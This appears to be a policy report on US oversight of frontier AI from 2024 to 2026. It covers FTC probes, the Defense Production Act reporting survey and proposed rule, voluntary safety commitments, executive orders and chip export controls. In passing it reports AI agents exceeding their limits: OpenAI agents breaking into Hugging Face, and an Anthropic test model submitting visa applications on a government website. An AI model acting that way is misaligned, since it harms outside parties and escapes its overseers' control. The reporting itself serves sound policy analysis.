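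The FTC also proposed a new use of Section 5 in 2026, in a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government should not judge what is true. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that Congress cut back the agency's powers in response to its 1978 proposal to limit television advertising to children. So Congress, as well as the courts, can check an agency that stretches Section 5 too far. The FTC seemed aware of its limits when it drafted a policy on prices set from a shopper's personal data. It conceded that it could not ban the practice and focused on sellers that conceal it, according to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026).

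On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the agency would probably examine harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. It also says that President Trump and people close to him had been arguing that the FTC and the Justice Department could enforce existing law against AI companies without new regulation.

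In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception case, which would be easier to bring than an unfairness case over the Hugging Face attack. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that an internal test of a model nobody could yet buy substantially injured consumers.

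Ferguson said in September that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This is consistent with his Rytr dissent, which opposed blaming a toolmaker for its users' fraud. That reasoning gives OpenAI less protection over Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when the inquiry became public. An earlier inquiry offers little guide to the outcome. In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking how it handled personal data and developed its models, but the agency had brought no public case against it by the end of 2024.

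## Mandatory disclosure: the 2024 survey and the reporting rule that was never finished

A disclosure law requires every company of a certain kind to hand over certain information, without an investigation or any suspicion of wrongdoing. By contrast, the FTC could send subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 because it had already opened an investigation into them. The federal government began to create a disclosure duty for frontier AI in 2024, but it had only conducted one compulsory survey and proposed one rule when a new president revoked the executive order behind both.

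### Four duties that people call disclosure

AI disclosure can mean any of four duties, and a company can owe one without owing the others. Reporting to the government means giving information to an agency, usually in confidence. Publication means making information available to customers, rivals, researchers and injured people's lawyers. Notice to users means telling people something when they use a system, such as that they are talking to a machine. Incident reporting applies only after something has gone wrong.

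For frontier models in 2024, federal law provided only for reports to the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and others published system cards, which describe a model and some of its test results, but the companies chose what to include. Securities law required listed companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet to tell investors about material risks to their business, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private. No federal law required developers to tell people they were talking to an AI model, though passing a chatbot off as a human might have counted as deceiving consumers under the FTC Act. AI developers had no duty equivalent to carmakers' duty to report crashes.

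A confidential report can help officials prepare for a danger, but it does not directly help a hospital decide whether to patch its software this week, because the hospital cannot read it.

### What section 4.2 demanded

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require the reports. This instruction applied to the Secretary, not to companies, so in practice a company's legal duty began when the department sent it a demand.

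The order covered developers of potential dual-use foundation models and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, including individuals and universities. A cloud provider with a large enough data center would have had to report it even if the provider never trained its own model.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, also required developers to report how they protected training against sophisticated attackers, how they physically and digitally secured the model weights, and what they had done in response to red-team results.

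Until NIST issued its testing guidance, the red-team results had to include any tests the company had run in four areas: helping non-state actors seeking biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models were still in draft at the end of 2024, so this interim requirement probably applied for as long as the order was in force.

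Cluster owners had to report less: that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

For developers, the threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for biological ones. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, its machines were in one data center, and the network connecting them ran at over 100 gigabits a second. Network speed matters because thousands of chips can train one model together only if they exchange results quickly.

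### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), now 50 U.S.C. 4555. Section 705 lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act.

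In 2003 Congress added a sentence clarifying that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before the government uses the power, the section requires a competent official to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the unit that runs export controls and surveys the defense industrial base. The survey regulations, as BIS reproduces them for companies, require every recipient to answer completely and on time. A company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied. A confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from answering. BIS may exempt some recipients, such as those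 with no physical presence in the United States or those less than a year old, but it does not have to.

If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that defies the court can be held in contempt. Willfully refusing to answer is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run, so the court order and the threat of prosecution for individual executives carry more weight.

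The same section keeps the answers from the public. BIS treats everything in a survey response as confidential, and nobody may publish or disclose it unless the official in charge decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully withholds one.

### The survey of 26 January 2024

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. According to a later BIS notice (Federal Register, 2024), the survey was mandatory and went to companies that BIS had identified as "developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models".

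The notice does not include the recipients' names or number. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) expected the order to reach companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. A useful survey would probably have included them, but that is an inference from the order's terms. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require reports on the most powerful models, including safety test results. Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out that this announcement seems to have referred to the survey.

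BIS has told the public almost nothing about the answers. In September 2024 it called the exercise a "pilot survey" and, as FedScoop reported, said it had found that the information would be "vital" for making sure that models were safe, reliable and resistant to attack. BIS had a reason to say this, because it wanted to collect more information. It also referred to "companies that completed the survey", so it seems that at least some did, but it did not disclose how many had reported a model or cluster above the thresholds.

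The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the survey was a one-time request. The imaginary company with the dangerous model of October 2024 therefore probably had no fixed deadline for reporting the new test results unless BIS wrote to it again. BIS proposed its rule partly to close this gap.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the survey a regular requirement. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

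Under the proposed rule, a covered company would email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any clarifying questions. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

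If the rule had been in force, a company planning to start a large training run on 1 March 2025 would have had to notify BIS on 15 October 2024, because the six-month window ran to 15 April. BIS could have had the company's answers before the end of the year, well before training started. But a company that decided on 20 October to start a run on 1 November would not have had to report it until 15 January, when the run might already have been over. Frontier developers usually plan their largest runs many months ahead, so this loophole was probably small.

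The questions would have covered the subjects in section 4.2, but BIS wrote that they "may not be limited to" those subjects. Like the order, the rule would not have required companies to run any tests, and it would not have let BIS delay a release.

BIS also adjusted the thresholds and asked for comments on them:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | more than 10^26 operations | the same |
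| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | more than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | over 100 gigabits a second | over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster location | a single data center | no such condition |

Sparsity means that a chip skips multiplications by zero. Chipmakers advertise higher speeds with sparsity, and the new wording kept those speeds from pushing a cluster over the reporting threshold. The higher network speed requirement presumably excluded ordinary data centers. Dropping the single-site condition widened the rule, because a developer could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a well-connected cluster between two sites.

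Hooker had complained that nobody had specified how to count operations, and the draft did so in part. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, would count as two operations. "Training" would include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, whereas Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the draft left unclear whether a company had to add its fine-tuning runs to the original one.

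BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

BIS accepted comments until 11 October. The developers likely to be covered did not oppose the idea. According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions, and careful handling of what it sent. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it only for the purpose in the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group that the rule would not have covered, asked BIS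 to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would burden developers and threaten their business secrets.

### How few models of 2024 the thresholds caught

A cluster at the threshold performs 10^20 operations a second, so at full speed it would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a third of its peak speed, it would take about five weeks.

The size of such a cluster depends on the chip and on which operations are counted. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs slightly more than 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Elon Musk said his company xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis that year. That cluster falls about 1% short of the threshold in 16-bit operations but reaches nearly twice the threshold in 8-bit operations, which the H100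 performs twice as fast. Neither the order nor the draft rule specified which to count.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models from public clues, since developers rarely publish the figure. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, fall on either side of the line:

| | Training compute | Share of the threshold | Time on a threshold cluster at full speed |
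|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20% | 2.3 days |
| Reporting threshold | 10^26 | 100% | 11.6 days |
| Grok 3 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | 53 days |

GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model when President Biden signed the order, and OpenAI could have used four times as much computing power to train it without crossing the reporting threshold. BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The reporting duty therefore covered almost none of the models on sale in 2024.

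The duty also covered planned training runs above the 10^26 threshold, which a company had to report if BIS asked. Musk said in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pre-training was complete, so xAI must have carried out much of that run in 2024, while the order was in force. The public record does not show whether xAI reported it. The threshold meant that the government would hear mainly about models nobody outside the company had seen, which is more useful than receiving reports on models the public could already examine, as it would have with a threshold at GPT-4's level.

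The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A cluster at the reporting threshold would pass 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes, and ten thousand of the older A100 chips would take about nine hours. That could have brought in companies and research institutes with far less money than a frontier developer, which may be why BIS wanted to handle them separately.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed this

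Republican officials attacked the legal basis soon after the order appeared. Twenty state attorneys general objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 2 February 2024. At a U.S. House hearing the next month, the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" and complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset".

*Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), testimony at that hearing by a former chief technologist of the FTC, raised three objections. First, Chilson argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase defense production, for instance by giving government contracts priority, while section 4.2 of the order produced only "reams of filings". Second, he said the president should not have acted before Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills. Third, he argued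 that the act is meant for emergencies, and that AI was developing quickly in the US, which already led the world in it.

The emergency objection is the weakest, because nothing in section 705 requires an emergency. Even Mehra (2025), a critic of the order, quotes the act as covering defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency" in *Executive Orders on AI*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center. Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 about a bill he had just signed, saying that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on American businesses.

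The objection about pending bills is also weak, because a bill that Congress has not passed does not limit a statute that it has. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court did count Congress's repeated refusals to enact a similar program against the agency, but the EPA was claiming the power to reshape an industry, while BIS was claiming the power to collect information from one.

The argument about production deserves more attention, because the statute ties the information to the administration of the act. BIS answered that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know whether American companies were building enough models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where a malfunction could kill people, and whether enemies could steal or sabotage them. Bullock adds that Congress has widened the act's definition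 of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have relied on the act for purposes unrelated to weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas in 2000 and 2001. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

The government sometimes described its purpose less carefully, in terms that sound more like general oversight of a technology than a study of military supply. When BIS announced the rule, the responsible assistant secretary, Thea Rozman Kendler, said it would help "identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research", as quoted in Paul Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

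Mehra makes the most careful argument on the critics' side. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that a court would look for a real connection between the order and the act's purpose. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required such a connection when reviewing an order by President Clinton on government contractors. In her view, section 4.2 fails because the order rests on vague worries about ethics, bias and the labeling of AI content. But she takes those worries from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 has its own statement of purpose, which mentions the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

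She also thinks a court might apply the major questions doctrine because compliance could be costly, though she gives no dollar figure. BIS estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. That estimate may be too low, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a reporting rule covering 15 rich companies to have vast economic significance.

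A better objection rests on section 705's requirement that the government define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using the power, a requirement both sides mostly passed over. A single survey on stated subjects easily meets it, but a permanent rule that would have let BIS ask about anything, with a list of subjects that "may not be limited to" those named, fits it less well. OpenAI's request for standardized questions and a single permitted use would have made the rule easier to defend in court as well as easier for OpenAI.

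The January survey was probably lawful, and a final rule with a closed list of subjects probably would have been too. A few months earlier, Bullock and colleagues had put the act among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI. Mehra accepts that courts would probably defer to an order that made developers disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. The two sides are therefore closer than the word "illegal" suggests, since both would have let a president demand security information from AI companies for a well-defined defense purpose.

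No court ruled on the question. Bullock expected that only a company covered by the rule could sue, and the leading developers did not want to. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

### After 20 January 2025

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Order 14110, and he did so on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to AI.

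BIS did not finish the rule in the 101 days between the close of comments and the inauguration. In October 2024 Bullock had thought an amended version was likely "in the near future" unless the next administration changed course. A final rule would have stayed in force after the executive order ended, because it would also have rested on the DPA, but the draft was not binding. The rule would have become section 702.7 of BIS's survey rules. In July 2026 those rules still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

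The underlying power outlasted the order. BIS's general survey rules are still in effect, and as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force, the department could send AI developers a new survey without a new statute if the president wanted one.

Since then, the Trump administration has mostly asked for information instead of demanding it. The testing under its June 2026 order is voluntary, and so is the White House accord of September 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord's internal and external auditors report to a committee of the company's board. As described there, the audits do not go to the government or the public. Another order, signed the same day as the accord, tells agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that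 this order imposes no obligations on private parties.

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump set up that month, said that reporting and fixing AI security incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary step. Without a statute, a regulation or a formal demand under the DPA behind it, the statement is only a request. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story by way of the Anadolu news agency, adds that the story did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report.

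Companies may still comply with it. Around the same time, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public website in August, and one more in May. Officials had processed none of them. Anthropic also published a report on several incidents, without naming the systems involved. A legal duty to report would have set a deadline, defined what counts as an incident, and imposed consequences for leaving one out.

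The FTC's subpoenas are compulsory, but they are part of one investigation and will end with it. Some states now require reports from frontier developers, and several bills in Congress would create a federal duty, but as of early December 2026 none had become law. The Super Intelligence Force's own report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027, under the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

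## Voluntary commitments and what could make them enforceable

Federal law required little of frontier developers in 2024, but the largest had publicly promised to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their dangers. A safety or disclosure statute might have imposed many of the same duties and penalized developers who ignored them. Without one, breaking a promise had legal consequences only if some other law applied.

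### The promises in force at the end of 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test major new models for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. They also agreed to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish a report on each significant new model. The remaining commitments were to find ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

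The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies promised to test their models but not to hold back a model that tested badly. The imaginary company that released a hacking model in October 2024 could have signed all eight commitments, published its alarming test results and released the model without breaking any of the commitments.

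The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. No such regulations followed, so the commitments outlasted Executive Order 14110.

In May 2024, 16 companies went further at an AI summit in Seoul, and the number of signatories later grew to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. But each company set its own level, and the deadline for publishing had not arrived by the end of 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine approaches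 to governing frontier AI and places the Seoul commitments among the two with the lightest requirements.

Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. If tests show that a model has reached one of the dangerous abilities listed in a framework, such as giving serious help to an amateur weapon maker, the company has to add specified protections before it goes further. The company runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the protections are good enough. It can report some of this in the model's system card.

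In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December 2024, after each model's release. The agreements did not provide for public reports, so the institute could have withheld the results.

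| | Who made the promise | What it covered | Who could enforce it | Penalty of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies | testing, security and public reports | nobody named | none |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first, 20 in all | a published framework and a limit on severe risk | nobody named | none |
| Safety frameworks | each company for itself | protections matched to a model's dangerous abilities | the company | none |
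| System cards | each company for itself | whatever the company chose to publish | nobody | none |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | early access for government testers | nobody named | none announced |

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no items and searched the public record for evidence that each of the 16 companies had satisfied each item by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

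The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.)

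These scores measure public evidence, so they may understate what companies did. A company might have had excellent security and good reason not to publicize it, and only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish their results. But some scores were generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, though only eight made models that produce either.

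The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because it had promised to.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

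The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the items and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Every company in the 2024 index had submitted a report, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for information about six companies, including Anthropic. Even so, some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic five.

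Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least. Without that figure, outsiders could not reliably tell which models had crossed a legal threshold based on compute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, publishing scores can discourage extreme secrecy, but it probably won't make the leading developers much more open.

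### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic's original scaling policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy let Anthropic's board approve changes. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version, which replaced it in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

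The new version relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports. That could help outsiders judge Anthropic's conduct, but it does not replace a commitment to stop. The change seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limit, unless Anthropic sets the limit high enough that its models stay below it. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to change the policy, and doing so broke no law. A federal agency could not have dropped such a duty from a regulation so easily.

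OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It also released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the White House commitment depends on whether GPT-4.1 was a "significant" release and more powerful than the models the commitment used for comparison, and no one was responsible for deciding that.

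These changes show why a promise is fragile when it depends on what competitors do. Each company has a plausible reason not to be the only one that slows down, and a voluntary commitment cannot bind the others. A statute could remove that reason by binding competitors too, at least those subject to American law.

### Three ways to enforce a voluntary promise

A voluntary commitment can become enforceable if a law attaches consequences to breaking it. Consumer-protection law, contract law and negligence law could all do this for frontier AI.

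The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice under Section 5. It has long done this with privacy policies, which companies also write themselves. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The same approach could work against a developer that claimed in a system card to have run a test it never ran. It would work much less well for the White House commitment to give "significant attention" to certain risks, because almost any company can claim to have done that. The FTC also wouldn't have much of a case against a company that openly changed its policy before acting differently, as Anthropic did.

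By the end of 2024 the FTC had not brought a case against any frontier developer for breaking an AI safety commitment. The subpoenas it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 are the closest it has publicly come to doing so.

A contract is the more direct way to enforce a voluntary commitment. If a customer writes a developer's testing promise into a contract, the customer can cancel or sue when the developer breaks it. Federal contractors face a stronger threat under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The government could use the same law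 against a developer that lied about safety testing, but only if the contract made the testing a condition.

No standard federal contract term in 2024 required developers to keep their White House or Seoul promises, and the government had not publicly enforced those promises through a contract. The testing agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what each side intends without giving either a right to sue. Contract terms could become more important. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make meeting certain safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. But federal buyers can also press developers to loosen their restrictions. In 2026 the Defense Department had a dispute with Anthropic because the company would not drop some of its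 limits on military uses of its models.

In a negligence suit, an injured person has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. Voluntary commitments could help show what reasonable care was. If 16 companies agreed to have outsiders test powerful models, a developer that didn't would find it harder to argue that nobody expected such testing. A developer's own safety framework could also be evidence that the developer knew about a danger.

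A developer that follows industry practice can still lose a negligence case. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug operators did not supply radios. A company that breaks its own rules is not automatically negligent. Many courts let a jury consider such rules without treating them as the legal standard, partly because a company would otherwise be worse off for promising more than the law requires.

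By the end of 2024, no court had held a frontier developer negligent for breaking a voluntary commitment. Plaintiffs have since begun to use companies' own documents in lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, citing in their complaint the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration first expanded the testing agreements. In early May 2026 the renamed institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that they allow the government to test models before and after release. CIO Dive reported that NIST later took down its announcement of the agreements without explanation.

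Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find software flaws on a large scale, had alarmed officials that spring. An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to examine new models. President Trump declined to sign it on 21 May after technology executives and some of his advisers said this was too long. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

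The order gave several agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Rules protect confidentiality and trade secrets when a developer gives the government early access to a covered frontier model. The developer and the government can then choose together which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model next. Those partners could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have similar tools.

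The order does not bind developers. Unlike Order 14110, it does not invoke the Defense Production Act or any other statute that would let the president command them. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the government cannot veto a launch, and participating developers still decide when to release their models. The firm expects that parts of the framework may later appear in purchasing standards and contracts, which would make it possible to enforce them through contracts.

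Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to participate, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

The public has had little way to judge whether it works. On 9 September, more than five weeks after the deadline, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but wanted the standards and procedures made public. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

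### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* does not list Microsoft or Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, as signatories.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess them. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems. The 2023 commitments had included outside testers, but not this role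 for a board committee.

President Trump described the voluntary accord as "morally binding". The wording quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* does not set a level of danger above which a company must keep a model off the market. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The outside audit is the most useful addition, but the signatories left its terms open. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) adds that it does not define who is qualified to conduct an audit or what counts as independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask it to examine only the safest parts of the system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter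 qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 federal law has limited what else those auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and a federally supervised board inspects their work.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage because it avoids government licensing. It also predicts that the FTC could punish companies that break the accord, since they made their promises publicly. That is plausible for a company that never hires an auditor, but less so for one that hires a weak auditor, because nobody has defined a strong one. A new company that had not signed would have made no promise to break, although a court might eventually treat the accord as industry custom.

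There is little public evidence of compliance so far. The auditors report to the company's board, so the public might not find out whether a company has carried out every step or skipped one. In early November, more than five weeks after the signing, Desai was still urging the signatories to set minimum qualifications, publish methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

The Cato Institute worries mainly that no document limits how the government may punish a company that falls short of its commitments. Officials could use powers that Congress created for other purposes. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Developers would have good reason to consider this when deciding whether to decline a voluntary request.

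## Export, cloud and investment controls: binding rules with a different purpose

Export controls, which the government applied to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, do not depend on a company's agreement. They were the strictest federal rules affecting frontier AI in 2024. Exporters needed permission to ship certain chips, officials could refuse it, and violators could go to prison. A second set of rules, on American investment in Chinese AI companies, was final by the end of the year. Both sets of rules governed who could obtain chips and capital, and neither required models to meet a safety standard.

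### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that power to require licenses for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment and goods meant for Chinese supercomputers. BIS expanded the rules in October 2023.

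The controls depend on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its H100 but had slower connections to other chips. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test, so it covered the H800, and added a test of performance relative to a chip's size. Companies again designed chips just below the limits, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office.

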